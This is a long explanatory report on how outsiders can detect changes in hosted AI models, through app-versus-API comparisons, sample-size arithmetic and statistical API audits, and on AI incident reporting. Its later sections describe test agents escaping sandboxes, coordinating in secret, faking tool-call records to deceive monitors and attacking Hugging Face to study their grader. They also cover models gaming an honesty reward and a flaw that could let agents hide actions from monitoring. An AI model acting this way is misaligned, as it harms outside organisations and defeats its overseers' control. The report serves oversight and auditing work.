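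Neither can explain the earliest part of the decline. The AMD report estimated that thinking had fallen 67% by late February, before any of the three faults began. Cherny attributed this partly to the hidden reasoning and partly to "adaptive thinking", a mode introduced on 9 February in which Claude decides how long to think. The postmortem doesn't discuss adaptive thinking, so "documented in full" is an overstatement.

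The published evidence suggests that Anthropic kept making changes to save time or computing power and either missed or underestimated their effect on quality, which is a less sinister explanation than rationing. Two of the 2025 faults involved performance optimizations, and the first two changes to Claude Code were meant to cut delays. In the August 2025 notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it often makes "changes intended to improve the efficiency" of its systems. The 2025 account is also easier to believe because Anthropic sent an example of the compiler fault to the engineers who had developed the method, so people outside the company could check whether it was real.

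Outsiders could test noxa's claim by giving Claude the same tasks at the same effort setting through a subscription and through the API, at busy and quiet hours, and comparing how much it thinks. If subscribers got less thinking only at busy hours, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic's denial. But a test run now can't show what happened in March 2026. To check whether thinking fell as load rose, an auditor would need Anthropic's logs from January to April, with the effort setting, reasoning length and server load for each request. To check whether Anthropic meant to reduce quality, the auditor would also need internal records of why it made each change. Neither postmortem includes such evidence.

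### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints in October 2025 and found no single large cause, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). It found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that Codex became less accurate when it repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a fault in choosing tokens also made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, much as Claude had. The team removed the old hardware and began fixing the other problems. Unlike Anthropic, it also listed possible causes it had ruled out, including two months of prompt changes, though it gave no test scores for them.

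The search still missed a fault, which an outside programmer, johnzfitch, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. OpenAI had shipped it on 1 October, in security code that ran before the main program started. In January 2026 johnzfitch reported the cause on GitHub with benchmarks and steps for reproducing it, and OpenAI had a fix within a day. This is johnzfitch's own account, but Codex's code is public, so anyone can check the account against the report and the repair.

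## Tests that outsiders can run themselves

The programmer who found the last Codex fault could read Codex's code. For most AI products, outsiders can only send questions and study the replies, so they have to infer which layer changed by tracking where and when the replies change.

### Comparing the app with the API

The simplest way to narrow down which layer a reported fix changed is to ask the same questions in the app and through the API, before and after the fix. API requests don't include the app's system prompt, and they bypass most of its routing rules and product settings. A change that appears only in the app therefore points to one of those layers, or to a filter that covers only the app. If the replies change in both places, the weights or the serving software are more likely to be the cause, because the app and the API usually share them. Willison's letter-counting check on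 Claude Sonnet 4 was a small version of this comparison, but without the tests before the fix.

| Where the fault becomes rarer | Likely layer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| App only | Prompt, filter, routing or product settings | New weights in the app, which API customers get under a new name or at a later date |
| App and API, with the API name unchanged | Weights or serving software | A filter or added text that covers API requests too |
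| API only | Weights or serving software | The app's prompt had already suppressed the fault, so it had no room to fall there |
| Neither | No fix has reached the tester | The test is too small to detect the change |

The first row needs a follow-up test, because a developer that gives each snapshot its own API name will never change the model behind an old name. The tester should repeat the questions under the newest name. If the fault is rarer under that name but still as common as before under the old one, retraining is the most likely cause.

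The app and the API may also run different snapshots of a model. In March 2025 OpenAI offered its updated GPT-4o to API customers only as chatgpt-4o-latest, so a programmer who called a dated GPT-4o snapshot that month was not testing the model that ChatGPT used. Gradual rollouts and A/B tests can also give two users of the same app different models on the same day.

Prompts differ between users as well. An app may add a person's saved memories, custom instructions or tool descriptions, and Anthropic uses unpublished versions of its prompt in all chats with web search on. Testers can turn off memory and search, but they can't see what the developer adds for everybody. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that ordinary users typically have a fixed interface and no control over prompts or how the software picks tokens. Even API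 requests don't always reach the model unchanged, since xAI puts its own safety text before some of them.

Testers often have no results from before a fix, because they seldom know that one is coming. If the developer publishes its prompts, testers can produce those results later through the API. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic added "honest caveat" to the phrases that Opus 5 should avoid. A tester can still send Opus 5 the same questions through the API, first with the July prompt and then with the October prompt. If Anthropic keeps its commitment not to change the weights behind a model's name, the prompt explains any difference too large to be chance. Anthropic made other edits that month, so a third run, with only the new phrase added to the July prompt, would show whether that phrase was responsible.

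### How many replies a test needs

Suppose Opus 5 wrote "honest caveat" in 2% of its replies with the old prompt and in 1% with the new one. A tester who collected 100 replies with each prompt would expect to find the phrase in two of the old replies and one of the new. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Two probabilities determine how many replies are enough. The level of a test is the probability that it reports a change when nothing has changed, and testers usually set it at 5%. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size, and 80% is a common target. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of replies needed on each side is approximately

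*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the first term is 7.84, the term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. The tester therefore needs about 2,300 replies from before the change and another 2,300 from after it, and would expect to find the phrase about 46 times in the first set and 23 times in the second.

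Smaller tests are likely to miss the change. With 300 replies on each side, a tester has only about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference when the habit has halved. Changes in common habits are much easier to detect. A test needs only about 200 replies on each side to detect a fall from 20% to 10%.

A short program can collect 2,300 replies through the API. Collecting them by hand in the app, at one a minute, would take 38 hours, and the tester would have to do it twice. Volunteers could share the work, but their accounts would have different memories and settings.

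Comparing the app with the API takes even more replies. The tester has to show that the app's fall was larger than the API's. Finding a significant fall only in the app doesn't prove this, because the API test may have missed a fall. If the API rate stays at 2%, the comparison takes about 5,400 replies in each of the four groups (app and API, before and after), because the random errors in all four rates add up. For a habit that falls from 20% to 10% in the app and stays at 20% in the API, about 450 replies in each group are enough. The comparison is therefore practical for common faults but rarely for a habit that appears in one reply in 50.

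These numbers assume that the replies are independent. A tester who asks one question 2,300 times learns a lot about that question but very little about the model's general behavior, so it is better to ask many different questions, using the same set on each side of the comparison.

### A change in behavior that people read as a loss of ability

Even a large sample can mislead if the questions are badly chosen. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. In the paper's first version, the models were asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

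Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that some users took this as proof of their impression that GPT-4 was getting worse, and that some news outlets said ChatGPT was becoming stupider. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told the magazine that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University point out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The models listed the possible factors without checking them. GPT-4's default guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in mathematical ability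 on the first test.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Fine-tuning can change behavior a great deal while the capability remains, though users may have to word their requests differently to use it.

The results on programming show the same problem. The share of GPT-4's solutions that a programming site accepted exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June share was 70%, compared with 52% for March. GPT-4 had become better at solving these problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code, which was still a nuisance for anyone whose software ran the code automatically.

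Chen and colleagues also repeated the prime test with a balanced mix of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score about the same as GPT-4 did in June, which supports the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor. But the March score is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that all the models were "equally awful". The choice of composites may explain the discrepancy, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30, which are the easiest to recognize as composite.

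Another task suggests that the scores fell because the June version of GPT-4 gained almost nothing from an instruction to reason step by step. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count "happy" numbers, which reach 1 if you keep replacing a number with the sum of its squared digits. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, without it. A tester who used only the step-by-step prompt would therefore have overestimated the decline.

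As a control in the revised study, Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on a survey of opinions. The March version's answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time, and the June version's 7.0%. From March to June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than randomness alone would produce. Anyone who tests a fix should run the unchanged version twice in the same way.

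In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed three difficulties with testing language models: results can depend on the wording of the prompt, a test may not measure what its name suggests, and the model may have seen the questions in training. All three can make a fix look better than it is. For example, if retraining changed a model from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", a tester who used only composite numbers would report that the fault was fixed.

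The study compared named API snapshots, so it couldn't show what had changed in the ChatGPT app, or when. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story".

### Checking whether an API still serves the same model

Statistical audits avoid some of these problems because the tester doesn't have to decide in advance which behavior matters. They compare two sets of replies and estimate whether the same model, run the same way, could have produced both.

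*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early version of such a test, developed to check companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. These companies can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, and they may never tell their customers. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, the researchers could run their own copy and compare its replies with those from each endpoint (one model as served by one company). For a closed model, a tester could instead compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones.

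The test compares replies two at a time and counts the positions where both have the same token. Suppose two replies from the reference copy match at *a* positions on average, two replies from the API match at *b*, and a pair with one from each matches at *c*. The statistic is *a* + *b* − 2*c*, which should be close to zero if both sets come from the same source. For example, if replies within each set match at 6 of 50 positions but replies from different sets match at only 4, the statistic is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. To check whether chance could produce such a value, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

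In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Some differed as much as a different model would have. Only two of the nine companies tested had disclosed optimizations that could change the replies.

The test works poorly when only some requests get a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a quantized model with replies from the original. When 20% of the replies came from the quantized model, the test did no better than chance. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 affected less than 20% of requests even in its worst hour, so this kind of test could easily have missed it.

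Other methods use more information from each request. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the probability of "water" after "take the tablet with" falls from 0.80 to 0.78. By the formula above, someone who could see only the chosen words would need about 6,500 replies on each side to detect the drop, whereas the log probability shows it almost directly.

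*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for model changes that sends an API the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. The test therefore compares two sets of ten requests, averaging each token's log probability within each set and then taking the average size of the differences between them. On small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

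The test is also cheap enough to run every hour. An earlier project tested five models four times a day with ordinary benchmark questions and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. However, the test needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies. Anthropic's API did not return them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, so outsiders checking Anthropic's commitment not to change its snapshots would have had to use the models' text output alone.

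In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper way to detect changes to a model behind an API. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. They then set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, close to zero, so that a tiny change in the model produces an obvious change in the replies. The probability of each token is proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the model's score for the token and *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have equal scores, each appears about half the time. If a change to the model raises one score by 0.01, that token still appears only about 50.2% of the time at a temperature of 1, but over 99.99% of the time at 0.001.

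The researchers find these prompts by sending each random input three times and keeping the ones that get more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs they tested.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that also needs only text. It turns each short reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, then checks whether replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date. It repeats this every few hours and adds up the evidence, so a small change can become clear over time.

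| Method | Sample | Cost | Detection in controlled tests | Results on live APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens (Gao and colleagues, 2024) | About 10 replies to each of 20–25 prompts on each side | Under $1 per audit | Median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 10 one-token replies on each side | $0.14 a year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices | AUC of 0.915 on very small changes | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
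| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | First tokens only, after a search for suitable prompts | About 1/30 of the next-cheapest text-only method | Comparable to methods that use log probabilities | Suitable for most of the endpoints tried |
| Stability Monitor (Leshin and colleagues, 2026) | 800 replies of a few tokens for each check | 800 short requests every few hours | Caught all five kinds of change, four of them at the next check | One flagged change confirmed by the provider |

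AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the same small changes, the token-matching test had an AUC of 0.670 and would have cost $146 a year. The figures in the table aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own models and changes. The four teams also assessed their own methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

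The hourly log probability tests are some evidence that OpenAI kept its API models stable. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. At 95% confidence, that rules out an average of more than about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, which is half the rate they found across all providers. They ignored small shifts to avoid false alarms, so OpenAI could still have made minor changes.

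### Whether an audit can identify the layer

None of these methods alone can distinguish retraining from a change in how a model is served. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to, because they think developers should disclose any change that affects the replies. In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that runs open-weight models. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Without that confirmation, an outsider could reasonably have suspected new weights.

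When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

Outside testing later detected one change at xAI, which affected Grok 4 at some point between July and October 2025. It could be the retraining that xAI had promised in July, but new hardware or an edit to the text xAI adds to API requests could produce the same test result. Without an explanation from xAI, outsiders can't tell which it was.

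Changes in product settings can also lead to false accusations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test for secret model swaps that flagged 78% of real swaps and only 8% of small changes in temperature. But it also flagged 61% of cases where only the model's reasoning effort had changed. A customer who used such a test on Claude Code in March 2026 might have concluded that Anthropic had swapped the model, when it had lowered the default effort. The test's estimate of the share of replies from another model helps somewhat to distinguish the two, since it averaged 53% for real swaps and 14% for changes in effort.

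According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a provider's choice of default system prompt, temperature or serving software can look like a different model in an audit that uses a single reference setup. The paper also reports that providers usually don't document these choices.

Auditors who can run the model's weights themselves can at least vary these settings and check whether any of them reproduces the API's replies. They may also need fewer API requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that takes one API reply per prompt and ranks it among several replies from a local copy. If the models are the same, the API's replies should be spread evenly across the ranks.

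For closed models, comparing providers is often the best way to narrow down the cause of a change. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud but none in the August 2024 snapshot on OpenAI's API. That suggests Microsoft changed its serving software or hardware, unless the model name on Azure referred to a different snapshot or Microsoft switched it to a newer one. If a model changes on every cloud at once, new weights are the more likely cause.

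The pattern of a change can also hint at its cause. At Chutes, another provider, the tokens for one model changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues concluded that the provider had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. If log probabilities change and later return to their old values, the developer has probably restored the earlier weights or undone a serving change, because further training would be unlikely to reproduce the same numbers.

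*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes audits of "shadow APIs", services that claim to resell access to well-known models. The token-matching test flagged GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at one of these services. But according to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the replies in the sample. A developer could also recognize a well-known test prompt and send it to the original model.

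### Recovered prompts and what models say about themselves

People who have compared recovered prompts with published ones have mostly found text missing from the published versions, such as Anthropic's instructions for Claude's tools. A recovered copy comes from one user's conversation on one date, so any other difference could be due to that user's settings.

A model's description of its own prompt is weaker evidence, since models are unreliable even about simpler facts. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models who they were, 500 times each. The models could often name their family and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell three other companies' models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models gave their real identity far less often. A developer's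 prompt can similarly affect what a model says about that prompt.

Most of the other layers are invisible to the model. Unless the developer adds a note to the conversation, the model's input won't show that a filter stopped an earlier reply, a router chose this model or engineers changed the serving software overnight. A user who asks a chatbot why it has got worse will probably get a fluent answer, but the model has no record of those changes to base it on.

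## Incident reports checked by outside investigators, and reports required by law

People who test a model from outside can't see the developer's internal logs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read some of its logs after its agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools) had attacked another company. OpenAI and the researchers published separate reports on the attack on 26 August, so readers can compare the developer's account with the outside researchers' account. OpenAI's posts on flattery and goblins and Anthropic's on degraded answers were not accompanied by outside reports.

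### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and announced its role on 21 July.

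About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test. Because the failure happened in testing, release notes and published prompts would not have shown it.

### What the investigators could see

The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

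OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the internal model or take data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on OpenAI to retrieve it.

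At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can't show how common a behavior was, because it leaves out agents that did nothing striking. For the third visit, OpenAI instead selected agents that had interacted with the main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then checked whether anything important was missing, which is much better than taking a developer's word for it. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period.

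Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis and checked samples by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI also set limits. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested itself about whether the test had contributed to the behavior. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced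 their judgment calls on drafting and redaction.

### Where the two reports agree and differ

Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, so the agreement between the two is some evidence that they are accurate, even though both rely on OpenAI's data. The reports agree on which models took part, how the agents communicated, the main steps of the attack and the importance of the impossible tasks. OpenAI adds that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700: (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

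The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, but didn't have a way to make an answer look honestly earned. The agents wanted one because they had read that the scorer might check. By their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. This effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

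OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published the same day, includes both explanations, so this is more a difference of emphasis than a contradiction. The difference still matters for the repair, because hiding the answers better would stop a model from copying them but do little about a model that studies how its work is graded.

OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues disagree more sharply about tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to falsify tool use had "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another, in about 7% of their transcripts. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".

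Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither report settles whether they do. If the records are the same, OpenAI's claim is wrong, and its monitoring, which depends on such records, is easier to deceive than readers would think. However, the known fakes were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the steps needed to set them up. The agents also seemed to make no effort to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would still have had plenty of evidence.

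OpenAI is the only source for the account of the warnings it missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs over two days and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing account, but OpenAI could have left things out. The period the investigators examined did not include the May events, and their questions did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident.

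OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed not to examine how well the safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the planned fixes would help. METR had earlier argued that a full investigation should cover the last two and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Critics thought OpenAI was getting too much credit. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If they didn't get it, the reader said, lawmakers should consider requiring such investigations.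 The comparison is apt in one respect, because airlines don't get to choose which questions crash investigators answer. But the three researchers learned far more in six days than outsiders have about any other fault described so far, and OpenAI invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete.

### The fixes, sorted by layer

Most of the repairs after the attack were to the places where OpenAI trains and tests models, so classifying them requires extra categories. Containment means limiting what a model can reach, for instance with a stronger sandbox. Monitoring means having software read a model's reasoning and actions and alert a person. A pause temporarily stops training or testing but doesn't itself change a model.

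On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests because an outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic posted on 31 August, describes its repairs.

| Layer | Fix | Date | Measure given | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
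| Retraining | OpenAI: reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions | None | None | None published; outside assessments planned |
| Retraining | Anthropic: undo three days of training; freeze and repair its training tasks | February; April, for about a month | Over 10% of tasks flagged | The July incidents came afterwards |
| Monitoring | OpenAI: read the reasoning in all tool-using training and tests of its strongest models | Required by 26 August | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Caught a new escape in September; reviewers found flaws in an earlier version |
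| Monitoring and filter | Anthropic: a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | By 31 August | None | None |
| Containment | OpenAI: remove shared credentials and block known routes | 5–6 July | None | Failed by 8 July |
| Containment | OpenAI: block ExploitGym, cut network access, build stronger sandboxes | 20 July for the first steps | None | A model reached the internet in September |
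| Containment | Anthropic: move high-risk security tests to stronger sandboxes | By 31 August | None | None |
| Prompt | Anthropic: state in every test prompt what is off limits | By 31 August | None | None |
| Pause | OpenAI: stop the internal model; pause some reinforcement learning | 25 July for the internal model | Does not apply | Largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| Pause | Anthropic: stop outside security tests and higher-risk training tasks | After the incidents, for several weeks in the case of training | Does not apply | Most training had resumed by 31 August |

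The failed repair of early July shows that an exact date for a change doesn't establish that the change worked. OpenAI made the change and could say exactly when, but agents got around it within two days. By 23 July, staff had also reported shutting down everything involving the internal model's family, but they then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Evidence that the monitoring works

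The evidence is stronger for monitoring than for any of OpenAI's other fixes. In October, the company replayed the recorded attack with its expanded monitoring system switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

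Replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test. When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts, it tuned its monitors to kinds of behavior it already knew had occurred. If the deployed system has the same tuning, it should do well on this attack but might do worse on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also didn't report a false alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff for one in ten harmless tasks would have caught the attack too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

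The September incident is better evidence because nobody had prepared for it. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and three minutes later a person started reviewing the alert while the run continued. The monitoring worked in that case, but containment had failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it.

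METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring system in a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published a summary on 22 October.

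That review gave readers less information than the August investigation had. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable here, as it is for filters, but the reviewers could have been allowed to say whether the patches worked without describing the vulnerabilities.

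OpenAI has widened its monitoring in stages. In August it required monitoring for tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of October the system covered all its frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, plus internal use of Codex. By 18 November it covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These are OpenAI's own statements, but an auditor could check each one against a list of the company's workloads.

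### A claim about prompts

OpenAI made a claim about the prompt layer that is worth testing independently. It first ran ExploitGym with a short, generic system prompt. It later used the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from one of its products, and reported that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x". If that holds up, the prompt layer, which takes hours to edit, prevented most of the behavior that OpenAI now hopes to train out.

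The evidence is thin. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary, and "can drop" suggests a best case rather than an average. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so nobody can tell which change helped. The technical report names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, without saying whether OpenAI tested both. The obvious experiment is to test the old and new prompts in both the old and new harnesses. Outside testers could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI switched off the cybersecurity filters for them, as it did for Wijk and colleagues.

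Anthropic also found fault with the prompts. In its incidents, the prompt included a false statement that Claude had no internet access, so Claude may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still makes sense if somebody has misconfigured the sandbox. Anthropic gave no test results for this change, although it would be one of the easiest fixes in the table to test.

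### Retraining and its causes

OpenAI has described the aims of its retraining in detail. It is building training tasks that teach models to stay within their permissions and to be wary of other agents, and it says many advances are already going into its next models. But it has not given dates or rates of misbehavior before and after retraining. It did publish charts showing that some kinds of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Repeating these measurements on a retrained model would be the natural way to show that the fix had worked.

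In a more convincing experiment on the cause, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that could be solved by cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty training tasks can produce such behavior. It doesn't show that Anthropic's clean-up in April removed enough of them, and Anthropic suspects that the ones it missed contributed to its incidents. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

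The February incident Anthropic describes is the closest here to an ordinary rollback. Its Mythos Preview model had begun writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and continued training. Customers never used the discarded version, so nobody outside the company would have known about it without Anthropic's post.

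OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold when the company published its reports on 26 August. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Outsiders could date the end of the pause from that post, but they couldn't check the safety evidence behind the decision to restart.

Anthropic said in August that it planned an independent review by METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced in November with four organizations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.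 Depending on the work, assessors may see model versions, source code and training data. That access would be enough to check a claim about retraining, which the August investigators couldn't do.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering the link, and it dated its later updates to the notice. It was much slower to disclose another case. In June 2026, one of its agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, and the case then became public.

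The government therefore learned of the event between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August the company found out. The event was at least 72 days old when the government learned of it. An organization that doesn't know about a break-in can't look for stolen data, change its passwords or warn the people affected.

That total combines two delays. Better monitoring could shorten the first, from June to August, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. The second lasted until 10 September, while people passed on what they knew, and a legal deadline could shorten it.

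### Who receives reports required by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require incident reports from developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act will require them too from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires reports from providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

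| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | A critical safety incident, on similar lines | A "serious incident", such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
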